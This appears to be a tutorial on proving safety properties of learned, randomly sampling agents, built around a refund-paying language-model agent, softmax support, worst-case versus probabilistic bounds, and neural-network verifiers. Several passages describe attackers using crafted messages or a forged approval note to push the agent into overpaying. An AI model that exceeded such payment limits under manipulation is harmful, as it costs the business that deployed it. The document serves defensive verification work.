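# Worst-case verification of learned agents whose behaviour is unpredictable

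## What a guarantee says about an agent that acts by chance

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to chips, communication protocols and control software, whose rules are written by people and can be read by others. Learned agents are harder to verify. An *agent* is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, and a learned agent gets its decision rule from training. Many learned agents choose their actions partly by chance, so two runs from the same start soon diverge. A guarantee about such an agent has to rule out some outcomes or put an upper limit on their probability. Both are possible even though nobody can prove what the agent will do next.

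The running example is an invented shop that lets a language-model agent answer refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message and can then look up the order, ask a question, hand the case to a human or pay money back. It does these things through *tool calls*, which are structured requests to run a program. A payment is a tool call that includes a refund request number and an amount. Staff can record an approval for a refund request, but the agent has no tool to do so. The requirement is that the agent never pays more than 100 euros on one refund request without a recorded approval.

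### Policies, traces and models

The agent's *policy* is its decision rule, which maps what the agent has seen to an action or to probabilities over actions. The shop's 100-euro limit is not a policy in this sense, although security engineers would call it one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary between runs, describes a language-model agent as a loop. The software assembles a context from the conversation, stored material and the available tools. The model generates text, a parser turns the text into an action, the outside world returns an observation, and the state changes. A *trace* is the record of states and actions from one run, whether complete or cut off early.

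A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens, so that any violation shows in a finite trace. For the shop:

at every step of the trace, if *paid* > 100 then *approved* is true,

where *paid* is the total paid so far on the request. Two payments of 60 euros break the rule at the second payment, although each looks harmless alone, which is why the property concerns traces and not single actions. Once the violation has occurred, nothing later in the trace removes it, even if the customer sends the money back. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is a different sort of requirement: however long the silence has lasted, the answer might still come, so no finite trace refutes it. "Every customer gets an answer within 48 hours" is a safety property again. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of verification for language-model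 agents, use the term more loosely, for any requirement on a plan that an engineer can write in a temporal logic (a formal language for statements about sequences). Readers should check which sense a claimed guarantee uses.

Proving anything about traces also requires an *environment model*, a formal description of how the world responds to the agent's actions. The usual form is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states with a starting state, a finite set of actions, and a function *P* that gives, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over next states. It adds labels that mark the states relevant to the requirement. In a model of a shop, a state might record the order value, the total paid and whether an approval exists. A payment call might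 succeed with probability 0.98 and time out with probability 0.02 (illustrative numbers).

An MDP leaves the choice of action open. Once somebody supplies a policy π, the choice disappears and only chance remains. In a state *s*, the probability of moving to *t* is

Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) · *P*(*s*, *a*, *t*),

the probability of each action times the probability that it leads to *t*, summed over actions. The result is a *Markov chain*, in which every event has one definite probability. Older papers call the thing that fills in the choices a scheduler, a strategy or even an adversary, as *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) notes, and the last of these names hints at a second use of the open choices, to which the tree below turns.

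### Where the unpredictability comes from

*Sampling* is the most familiar source of chance. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) a score *z*. Software called the decoder converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature, and draws one token. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a customer-support agent's four candidate actions have probabilities of 63.7% (look up the order), 20.2% (escalate), 14.2% (ask for clarification) and 1.9% (deny the request) at temperature 1. The probability of denying the request drops to 0.1% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at temperature 2. It never reaches zero, because an exponential is always positive, so lowering the temperature makes a bad payment rarer but not impossible. The distribution's *support*, the set of outcomes with probability above zero, stays the same.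 Some decoders do shrink the support. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps the *k* likeliest tokens and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero.

Computers draw these samples with a pseudo-random generator, so an engineer can repeat a run by fixing the seed and keeping everything else the same. This helps in replaying an accident, but it gives no information about how the agent would behave with a different seed.

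At temperature zero the decoder always takes the likeliest token, but the output often still varies. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on twelve configurations, varying the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size (how many requests the server handles together). For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in a 16-bit number format, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across configurations. The competition set has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers shift the score a lot. The answers change because computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is likelier. In one case the model gave "know"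 a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one configuration, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another. With 32-bit arithmetic the variation almost disappeared.

Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, rejects that explanation for ordinary text generation, and shows that a graphics processor can repeat the same matrix multiplication a thousand times with identical bits. The lab argues that the order depends on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. It asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; at the next one, 992 placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens,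 New York" and 8 in "New York City". With routines whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the lab's explanation, at least in that set-up. These routines are slower, and in a separate test a run that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Serving software has begun to adopt them, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), though a shop that rents its model from a provider may be unable to require them.

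Even if the agent's policy were a fixed function, so that the same message always got the same response, the shop would not know what the agent does with a message nobody has tried. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens. They are counting outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to customers' messages, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

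The *environment* also varies. For example, the order database changes between two runs, a bank's server times out, or a colleague edits the refund terms. Some inputs come from *an attacker*, who looks for a message that makes the agent misbehave and then sends it again. Ordinary customers use odd phrasing by chance, but attackers choose theirs in response to the agent, so frequencies measured last month are a poor guide to what attackers will send.

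### Chance branches and adversarial branches

A model needs only two kinds of branch to represent all this. At a *chance branch*, the next step comes from a probability distribution. At an *adversarial branch*, a real or hypothetical opponent picks the next step. This is called nondeterminism in formal methods. The example below shows one refund request for a 180-euro order with no approval on record, using illustrative probabilities.

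```
The customer picks a message              ADVERSARIAL BRANCH
|
+-- plain complaint
|     The agent draws an action           CHANCE BRANCH
|     +-- 0.70  look up the order         no violation
|     +-- 0.29  pay 80 euros              no violation
|     +-- 0.01  pay 180 euros             VIOLATION
|
+-- complaint with a forged approval note
      The agent draws an action           CHANCE BRANCH
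      +-- 0.50  look up the order         no violation
      +-- 0.30  pay 80 euros              no violation
      +-- 0.20  pay 180 euros             VIOLATION
```

The probability of a violation in the tree is 0.01 if the customer sends the plain complaint and 0.20 if the customer forges a note, so it is at most 0.20 whatever the customer does. This bound is the maximum over the upper branch. It depends only on which options exist, not on how often customers choose each one, so an adversarial branch needs no probabilities. This also makes such a branch suitable for modelling an attacker, who would use any published frequency to decide what to do.

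A nondeterministic branch can also represent a choice whose probabilities are unknown. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) gives the example of a protocol in which several computers flip coins until they agree on a common answer. The model uses chance branches for the coin flips, which are fair. The order in which the computers take turns depends on network delays that nobody has measured, so the model lets an imaginary opponent choose it. Any result that holds for the worst order also holds for the real one.

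In the refund tree, the agent's policy is fixed, and the MDP leaves only the customer's choices open. To choose the agent's actions while an opponent chooses the customer's, a designer needs a stochastic game, in which two players make choices. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) treats stochastic games as an extension of MDPs.

One can always turn a chance branch into an adversarial one by dropping its probabilities and keeping every outcome that had a nonzero probability. The refund tree then becomes a list of possibilities, two of which are violations, so the claim "no trace overpays" is false for this agent however small the two probabilities are. If the payment program itself rejected the 180-euro call, both bad branches would end without a payment and the claim would be true regardless of the probabilities. Moon and Varshney (2026) explain in *Containment Verification*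 why randomness is no obstacle here. Once the outcome of every draw is fixed, a random agent has produced one particular sequence of actions, which a proof over all sequences already includes. Turning an adversarial branch into a chance branch requires supplying probabilities and justifying them.

| Source of unpredictability | Branch in the model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Chance, if the probabilities are available; otherwise adversarial | The decoder computes a distribution for each context |
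| Numerical differences | Adversarial | They depend on server load, whose distribution the user rarely knows |
| Behaviour on untried inputs | Adversarial | The policy is fixed but unknown |
| Environment | Chance for measured failure rates, otherwise adversarial | Timeouts have a record; next year's refund terms don't |
| Attacker | Adversarial | The attacker adapts |

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities shift with hardware and batch size. It found large shifts for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible ones near 0 and 1. The result near 0 is only partly reassuring for safety work, because a shift that is negligible in absolute terms can still double a probability of one in a million.

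### Three strengths of evidence

Moon and Varshney rank safety evidence by the set of situations it covers. The weakest covers only the cases somebody tested. For example, the shop might run 2,000 messages and see no overpayment, which shows only that those runs had none. Stronger evidence covers a stated distribution, such as a guarantee that the probability of an overpayment is at most 1 in 1,000 on requests drawn like last year's. This is a *probabilistic guarantee*. It may come from statistics on sampled runs or from a calculation on a model with known probabilities, and it no longer applies if the shop starts selling something new and the requests change. The strongest evidence is a *worst-case guarantee*, a proof that covers every case the model allows, however unlikely. For the shop, it would prove that no message and no random draw leads to an overpayment. A worst-case guarantee implies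 the other two, because if no case fails, then no tested case fails and the failure probability is zero under any distribution.

The ranking only makes sense for one property at a time. A worst-case guarantee on the size of payments doesn't cover whether the customer deserved the refund, and a shop might care more about a modest statistical bound on that. Moon and Varshney also hold that no method acting on the AI itself reaches the top level. This is a fair description of the training and monitoring techniques they list for language models, but it is too sweeping as a general rule, since verifiers can prove statements about small neural networks over every input in a stated region.

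### Sound verifiers and true claims they cannot prove

A verifier is a program that takes a model and a property and looks for a proof that the property holds in the model. It is *sound* if it never reports a guarantee that is false in the model. Such a guarantee can still be false for the real agent if the model leaves something out. For example, if the shop's agent can also issue gift cards but the model omits them, a sound verifier may certify the 100-euro limit while the real agent gives away 500 euros in gift cards.

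A sound verifier can fail to prove a property that holds. One that returned "cannot prove it" for every question would be sound, and useful verifiers also return this answer more often than their users would like, usually because they approximate. Suppose that for unapproved requests the shop's software takes a refund *r* between 0 and 100 euros and splits it into a card payment *c*, between 0 and *r*, and a bank transfer of *r* − *c*. The total is always *r*, so it never exceeds 100. A verifier that tracks only a range for each quantity, to save computation, has *c* between 0 and 100 and *r* − *c* between −100 and 100, because it does not track the link between *r* and *c*. Adding the upper ends gives a possible total of 200 euros, so the verifier cannot certify the limit even though the software always respects it.

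The verifier's error is harmless because it considered every total that can occur, along with some that can't. If all of these had stayed below 100, the real totals would have too. A more precise verifier would track the link between *r* and *c* and succeed, but it would need more time and memory. For programs with unbounded memory, however, computability theory shows that no verifier can be sound, always finish and prove every true safety property. A failed proof is therefore a reason to look further. If the verifier produces a trace that seems to break the rule, the engineer can replay it to find out whether the overpayment is real or an artefact of the approximation.

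## Deciding between a worst-case claim and a probabilistic one

Before anyone looks for a proof, the shop has to fix the exact claim. Call a trace a *violation* if it breaks the 100-euro rule. Let an *opponent strategy* be any rule that makes the choice at each adversarial branch, given what has happened so far. The refund requirement then has three versions:

1. *Sure*: no trace that the model allows is a violation.
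2. *Almost sure*: against every opponent strategy, the probability of a violation is zero.
3. *Bounded*: against every opponent strategy, the probability of a violation is at most ε, a limit such as 1 in 1,000 that the shop states in advance.

The sure claim is a worst-case guarantee. It implies the almost-sure claim, which implies the bounded one for any ε.

### When probability zero is not impossibility

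Doyen and Guha (2026), in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, illustrate the difference between "sure" and "almost sure" with a network that loses each message with a fixed probability *p*. The sender repeats the message until it gets through. The probability that the first *k* attempts all fail is *p*ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. For *p* = 0.1, it is one in 100,000 after five attempts. The message's eventual arrival is therefore almost sure, meaning that it has probability one. It is not sure, because any attempt can fail and the model includes a trace on which they all do.

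That trace has to be infinite. An overpayment happens after finitely many chance branches, each with a positive probability, so the product of those probabilities is also positive. If a finite model contains a violating trace, an opponent who makes the choices on that trace therefore produces a violation with positive probability. So for a safety property in a finite model, the sure and almost-sure claims are equivalent, and the shop has to choose only between "never" and "at most ε".

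In a model with continuous quantities, a failure can be possible and still have probability zero. Suppose a payment's delay is equally likely to be any real number between 0 and 1 second, and the software pays twice if the delay is exactly half a second. The model allows a double payment but gives it probability zero. Real clocks have finite resolution, so a real machine would record a delay of exactly half a second with a small positive probability.

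In *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness*, Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) distinguish a failure probability of zero from one that can be made arbitrarily close to zero. In their example, two robots have to get past a guard at a door too narrow for both. Each round, the guard watches one robot, and each robot uses its own private randomness to decide whether to cross. A robot that the guard catches can try again, but if both cross at once they break. If each crosses with probability ε per round, they eventually succeed with probability 1 − ε, which is 99% for ε = 0.01 and 99.9% for ε = 0.001, but no choice of ε gives 100%.

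The difficulty arises because the robots have to reach a goal. If they only had to avoid breaking, they could hide forever. Brice and colleagues prove more generally that, for safety properties in finite models, if policies can bring the violation probability arbitrarily close to zero, then some policy allows no violation at all. So if no policy can rule out a violation, an opponent can cause one with at least some fixed positive probability, whatever policy the designer picks.

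### What repetition does to a small probability

A small ε can be misleading when the agent handles many requests. A *forbidden proposal* is a payment call that would break the 100-euro limit if the payment software carried it out. Suppose, for illustration, that the shop's agent makes one with probability 0.0001 on an ordinary request and 0.02 on a request that an attacker has crafted.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of at least one forbidden proposal |
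|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary requests | 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 63% |
| 10,000 requests, each crafted with probability 1% | 1 − 0.999701¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 95% |
| An opponent sends 100 crafted requests | 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ | 87% |
| Chance treated as adversarial | None needed | A violating trace exists from the first request |

If each request independently avoids a forbidden proposal with probability 1 − *p*, then *n* requests all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose *p* is 0.0001 for ordinary requests and 0.02 for crafted ones. When 1% of requests are crafted, the average *p* is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.000299, and about two thirds of that comes from the crafted requests. The 95% figure depends on the share of crafted requests staying at 1%, but nothing prevents attackers from sending more.

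The opponent's chance is 87%, which is lower than 95%, but the opponent needs only 100 requests to reach 87%, while ordinary customers would have to send about 20,200. With 228 crafted requests, the opponent reaches 99%.

If the shop wants the chance of any forbidden proposal in 10,000 requests to be at most 1%, the same calculation gives a target *p* of about one in a million. This target holds even if the requests are not independent, for instance because one ambiguous sentence in the refund terms misleads the agent many times in a week. The probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 10,000 × 0.000001, or 1%.

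The probabilities don't affect the last row, so training that reduced the 0.0001 probability to one in a billion would greatly improve the first row but leave the last unchanged.

### Why a worst-case claim about a softmax policy must rest on something else

The agent in this illustration draws its tokens from a *softmax* distribution, the exponential rule described earlier, which gives every token a probability above zero in every context. A tool call is a finite string of tokens, and its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If a payment call has 40 tokens and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the call has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰, which is still above zero. The policy's support therefore contains every string up to the length limit. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) reports that softmax models give some probability even to token strings that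 the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, would never produce from any text.

A worst-case claim about the agent covers every output in the policy's support. The support of a softmax policy contains every possible output, so "no output that this policy can produce leads to an overpayment" means the same as "no output at all leads to an overpayment". Facts about the network's weights, training or instructions therefore cannot help prove the claim. A proof has to rely on something outside the policy, such as a payment program that rejects every forbidden proposal. If the payment program carries out every call it receives, the claim is false for every softmax policy, however well trained.

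This is consistent with the result of Brice and colleagues, even though better training might push the probability of an overpayment below any given number. Their proof takes the limit of a sequence of ever safer strategies. For the refund agent, that limit is a policy that gives forbidden payments a probability of exactly zero, which softmax policies can approach arbitrarily closely but never reach.

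Ignoring a forbidden call because its probability is 10⁻¹²⁰ replaces the worst-case claim with a probabilistic one. This is reasonable for that single event, which will almost certainly not happen in the lifetime of the universe. But the probabilistic claim requires proof that the probability is tiny in every context an attacker can create, and the softmax formula doesn't provide that bound. The same call might have a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰ after a plain complaint and 0.02 after a well-made forgery.

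The argument applies to unrestricted softmax output, and many deployed agents restrict it. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, give a common description of the alternatives. At each step the decoder picks the distribution *q* that maximises

Σᵥ *q*(*v*) · *s*(*v*) − λ · Ω(*q*),

where *s*(*v*) is the model's score for token *v*, Ω is a penalty on the shape of the distribution, and λ is the penalty's weight. The decoder may also have to respect hard constraints on *q*. If Ω is negative entropy, which penalises concentrated distributions, the answer is softmax with temperature λ. The penalty's slope is infinitely steep at zero, so moving a sliver of probability to an unused token always pays. Zeros can appear with other penalties, without a penalty, or under hard constraints.

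*Truncated sampling* restricts which tokens can be chosen according to their rank. Top-k sampling, described earlier, is one form. Another is top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. For three tokens *a*, *b* and *c* with scores of 3, 2 and 0, softmax at temperature 1 gives 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%, while top-k with *k* = 2 gives 73.1%, 26.9% and zero. If *c* is the token that begins a forbidden payment, the agent cannot make that payment in this context. But a customer's message that raises the score of *c* to 2.5 makes *c* possible again and rules out *b*. To prove that the agent never makes a forbidden payment, a verifier would have to show from the network's weights that, in every context any message could create, at least one token of every forbidden call falls below the cut. Rounding also truncates by accident, since in 32-bit arithmetic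 a token probability below about 10⁻⁴⁵ becomes zero.

*Greedy choice* is the case λ = 0, in which the likeliest token gets all the probability. Here the policy's weights might ensure that it never makes a forbidden proposal. Proving this still requires covering every context and, because of the numerical differences described earlier, treating either token in a near-tie as a possible choice. Verifiers can sometimes do this for small control networks. Under sampling, the crafted request in the illustration works 2% of the time, but an attacker who finds a message that works under greedy choice can keep using it because, numerical differences aside, the same message gets the same result every time.

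In *Grammar-constrained decoding*, a program sets the probability of every token that could not continue a valid output to zero before each draw. If the grammar allows payment amounts only from 0 to 100 euros, no single call can ask for 180, whatever scores the model gives the tokens. This worst-case claim about single calls is true because of the grammar, which engineers wrote and can inspect. A fixed grammar would still accept two calls of 60 euros on one request, for a total of 120. To prevent that, the surrounding program has to look up the total already paid and rebuild the grammar before each call, so the proof must also cover the program and its database.

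A constraint that secures a worst-case claim can invalidate a probabilistic one measured without it. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* examines conditioning, which removes the forbidden strings and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add to one. This can dramatically change the probabilities of the model's early tokens. If the shop measured how often its agent wrongly grants a small refund and then added a grammar, it would have to measure again.

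### What speaks for each claim

Having an opponent is a strong reason to want a worst-case claim. Even the 0.02 in the illustration describes only the crafted messages that somebody has tried. A better attacker may find one that works half the time, and a worst-case proof covers that message too.

The size of the harm and whether it can be undone also matter. The shop should expect one forbidden proposal in 10,000 ordinary requests. If that proposal costs 150 euros, the shop can treat the loss as a running expense and might sensibly decide that a stronger guarantee isn't worth obtaining. It can't treat the loss this way if the agent could delete the only copy of the order database, because after the first deletion there would be no later requests over which to average the loss.

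A probabilistic claim depends on accurate probabilities, and sometimes nobody knows them. A shop that has just opened, for example, has no record of timeouts or fraud, so it could only guess how likely they are. In *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, Badings (2025) compares knowing only the range in which a model's uncertain parameters lie with knowing a distribution over them. He considers assuming the worst case within the range more suitable for safety-critical settings, where little or no risk is acceptable, but warns that it generally gives more conservative answers.

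The main drawback of worst-case claims is that they are conservative. When a hazard is random and nobody can remove it, the only true worst-case claims may be too weak to use. Badings gives the example of a delivery drone that covers 55, 50 or 45 km in half an hour, depending on whether the wind is weak, medium or strong, each with probability 1/3. Over an hour, the drone is certain to fly only 90 km, the distance it covers in two half-hours of strong wind. It falls short of 100 km with probability 1/3 (1/9 for 90 km plus 2/9 for 95 km). An operator planning deliveries learns more from "at least 100 km with probability 2/3" than from "at least 90 km, always". In the refund case, a server might fail after making a payment but before recording it, so that a retry pays twice. If no design rules this out, the shop can measure how often it happens and bound the probability. A worst-case guarantee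 would require blocking every retry, including the harmless ones.

A *chance constraint* is a requirement that may fail with probability at most ε. A designer can choose ε and look for the best-performing system that satisfies the constraint. A larger ε allows better performance but more risk. At ε = 0, the requirement becomes the worst-case one, except for outcomes of probability zero.

A chance constraint limits how often violations happen, but not how severe they are. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) regard this as a weakness in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. They give each run a margin, which for a model race car in a hallway is how close the car comes to the wall. They then estimate risk measures over the margins of sampled runs, including the average over the worst few per cent. Suppose two refund agents each overpay on one request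 in 1,000, one by 1 euro and the other by 10,000 euros. Both satisfy the same limits on how often an agent may overpay, but their average overpayments in the worst 0.1% of requests are 1 euro and 10,000 euros. Such measures lie between the plain average and the worst case. They still depend on the distribution that produced the runs, so they do not help against an attacker who changes it.

### Worst case over opponents, probability over chance

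Like the refund tree earlier, the bounded claim takes the worst case over the customer's choices and keeps the probabilities of the agent's draws. Each opponent strategy τ gives a violation its own probability. The *maximal violation probability* is the highest of these, and the *minimal violation probability* is the lowest:

*p*ₘₐₓ = max over τ of Pr_τ(violation),  *p*ₘᵢₙ = min over τ of Pr_τ(violation).

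The bounded claim is that *p*ₘₐₓ ≤ ε. *Scalable Probabilistic Models for 802.11 Protocol Verification*, a paper on wireless networks, defines the probabilities of reaching a target state in the same way, but uses suprema and infima instead of maxima and minima because in general the extremes may not be attained. In a finite MDP, both are attained by memoryless strategies, which depend only on the current state, according to *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2018). A program can therefore compute the extreme probability and return a strategy that produces it, as the model checker Storm does. If *p*ₘₐₓ exceeds ε, the engineer also gets the most damaging attack in the model.

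When the number of steps is fixed, a simple recursion gives the answer. Suppose a customer can send *n* more requests, each ordinary or crafted, and let *V*ₙ be the maximal probability of a forbidden proposal among them. With no requests left, *V*₀ = 0. Otherwise

*V*ₙ = max over *m* of [*p*(*m*) + (1 − *p*(*m*)) · *V*ₙ₋₁],

where *m* is the type of the next request and *p*(*m*) is 0.0001 or 0.02. The opponent either succeeds now or fails now and continues with one request fewer. The crafted request always gives the larger value, so *V*₁ = 0.02, *V*₂ = 0.0396 and *V*₁₀₀ = 0.87, as in the table. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives 0.01 for 100 requests. This is the risk that remains when every customer is honest. If it already exceeded ε, no defence against attackers could save the claim.

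*V*ₙ approaches 1 as *n* grows, so an opponent with unlimited attempts will almost surely succeed, however small the chance of success on each attempt, as long as that chance doesn't shrink. A bounded claim therefore needs a horizon, such as "per request" or "per 100 requests from one customer", and something has to enforce it. If the shop suspends a customer after three requests and customers can't open new accounts, *p*ₘₐₓ per customer is about 6%. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* gives a requirement of this form for a robot: under all possible strategies, it enters a hazardous location at most 1.5 times on average in its first 20 steps.

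A maximal probability can describe the best case or the worst case, depending on who makes the choices the model leaves open. Volk and colleagues compute a maximal probability of 0.6314 for winning the board game Orchard. The players make the choices in that model, so this is the probability of winning with the best play. In the refund model, the customer makes the choices, so the maximum is what the worst customer can achieve. A reader who finds "*p*ₘₐₓ = 0.001" in a safety report needs to know which choices the modeller left open and who makes them.

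The calculation also assumes that the opponent chooses each message before the agent's random draw. Hydari and Iqbal treat the model's output as a deterministic function of its inputs once the state of the pseudo-random generator is fixed. If the shop used the same seed for every request, a crafted message that worked once would keep working under the same conditions. An attacker who knew the seed and could run the same model could search offline for a message that works on the first attempt. In either case, the shop should model the draw as an adversarial branch.

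The shop can also ask for a different strength of guarantee on each requirement. Doyen and Guha study systems that must meet one requirement surely and another almost surely. For the shop, these could be the 100-euro limit and eventually answering every customer, respectively. Combining requirements in this way can make the problem harder. For general requirements on infinite traces, a system may need unlimited memory to satisfy both, even without an opponent. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) gives an example in which a system can meet one requirement surely and another with probability arbitrarily close to one, but not equal to one.

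The shop's case is easier because its sure requirement, never to overpay, is a safety property. The designer can first remove every action after which an opponent or bad luck could force an overpayment, and then choose among the remaining actions to get customers their answers.

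## Verifying the learned policy itself

If a policy is a neural network whose weights are available, a verifier can prove statements about every input in a region without running the network on each one. The proof needs no environment model, because it concerns a single decision and not the events that follow. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, states the problem in this form: given a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs, show that

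for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*.

Tools usually describe both sets with linear inequalities to keep the problem manageable. The simplest input set is a box, which gives each input its own range.

The shop's language model is far too large for the tools described here, so suppose a small network makes the final decision. The network reads a few numbers, such as the order value, the days since purchase and the customer's past refunds, and scores three actions: pay, ask a question, or hand the case to a human. *X* might contain all orders above 100 euros without an approval, and *Y* all outputs in which "pay" does not score highest. The verifier returns a proof, a *counterexample* (an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*) or "unknown".

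Many published results concern *local robustness*, where *X* is a small region around one example. For an image classifier, *X* might contain every image that can be made by changing each pixel of one photograph by at most 1/255 of its range, and *Y* the outputs that leave the classification unchanged. Such a proof covers only the images in *X*.

### Intervals, lines and splits

Most networks in this field alternate weighted sums with a simple function, the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(*a*) = max(0, *a*). Take the tiny network

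*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), with *x*₁ and *x*₂ between 0 and 1.

*Interval propagation* computes the range of each operation's output from the ranges of its inputs. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and the computed range for their sum is 0 to 2. This bound is sound but loose, since *y* is the distance between *x*₁ and *x*₂ and never exceeds 1. Interval propagation does not account for the fact that the two ReLUs cannot both be positive, just as the range-tracking verifier in the refund example did not account for the link between the card payment and the bank transfer.

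Splitting the problem into two cases recovers the lost fact. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second ReLU is zero and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, the first ReLU is zero and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so *y* ≤ 1 always. The verifier could also halve both input ranges, which gives four smaller boxes, and plain interval arithmetic is enough to prove *y* ≤ 1 on each of them.

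*Linear relaxation* keeps some of the links between quantities by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If the input *a* of a ReLU lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, then

α · *a* ≤ ReLU(*a*) ≤ *u* · (*a* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, write *a* for *x*₁ − *x*₂, so that *l* = −1 and *u* = 1. The first ReLU is at most (*a* + 1)/2. The second has the input −*a* and is at most (−*a* + 1)/2. In the sum *a* cancels and leaves exactly 1, so the lines prove the true bound without any split.

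Lines do not always suffice. Consider

*g* = 2 · ReLU(*a*) − 4 · ReLU(*a* − ½),

with the same *a*. Its true maximum is 1, at *a* = ½. Intervals give 2. For the relaxation, the verifier needs the upper line of the first ReLU and, because of the minus sign, the lower line of the second:

*g* ≤ (*a* + 1) − 4α · (*a* − ½).

Without a split, the best slope, α = ¼, gives a bound of 1.5. Splitting on the sign of *a* lowers the bound to 1. If *a* ≤ 0, both ReLUs are zero and so is *g*. If *a* ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals *a*, and with α = ½ the bound becomes 2*a* − 2(*a* − ½) = 1.

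*Branch and bound* automates this combination. The verifier starts with the whole of *X* and repeats the following steps:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the region. If they lie inside *Y*, the region is finished.
2. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample. If one turns up, the property is false.
3. Otherwise, split the region, by fixing the sign of one ReLU's input or by halving the range of one network input, and treat each part as a new region.

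A ReLU is *stable* on a region if its input never changes sign there. It then outputs either zero or its input throughout the region, so the verifier can treat it exactly. Only unstable ReLUs make the bounds loose. Once the verifier has fixed the signs of all their inputs, the network is linear on the remaining part of the region, and a linear program (a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently) gives the exact answer. Branch and bound on a ReLU network is therefore *complete*, which means that with enough time and exact arithmetic it always reaches a proof or a counterexample. But 300 unstable ReLUs allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sign patterns, so the method is practical only if good bounds let the verifier discard most of them in large groups.

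### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

*Reluplex* (2017), an early landmark, presented a solver for systems of linear constraints and ReLUs that builds on the simplex method for linear programs. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU. To find out whether *y* can reach 1.5 in the first example, it might begin with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 0 and an output of 1.5 for the first ReLU. These values satisfy the linear constraints but not the ReLU, so the solver changes one of them and repairs whatever the change breaks. It splits on the sign of a ReLU's input only when repairs are not enough, and in many cases it never has to. According to *Reluplex*, this made it possible to analyse networks ten times as large as earlier methods could.

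The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs describing the aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The original work stated ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for 186 checks in total. In that work, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

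The same 186 questions are now a benchmark in an annual contest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools answered all of them within a limit of about two minutes per question. One of them, PyRAT, took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since most tools in 2026 ran on graphics processors. For 47 of the questions, the answer was a counterexample, which means the network lacks the property being checked. Whether such an output could contribute to a collision depends on how the aircraft then move, which the network alone does not determine.

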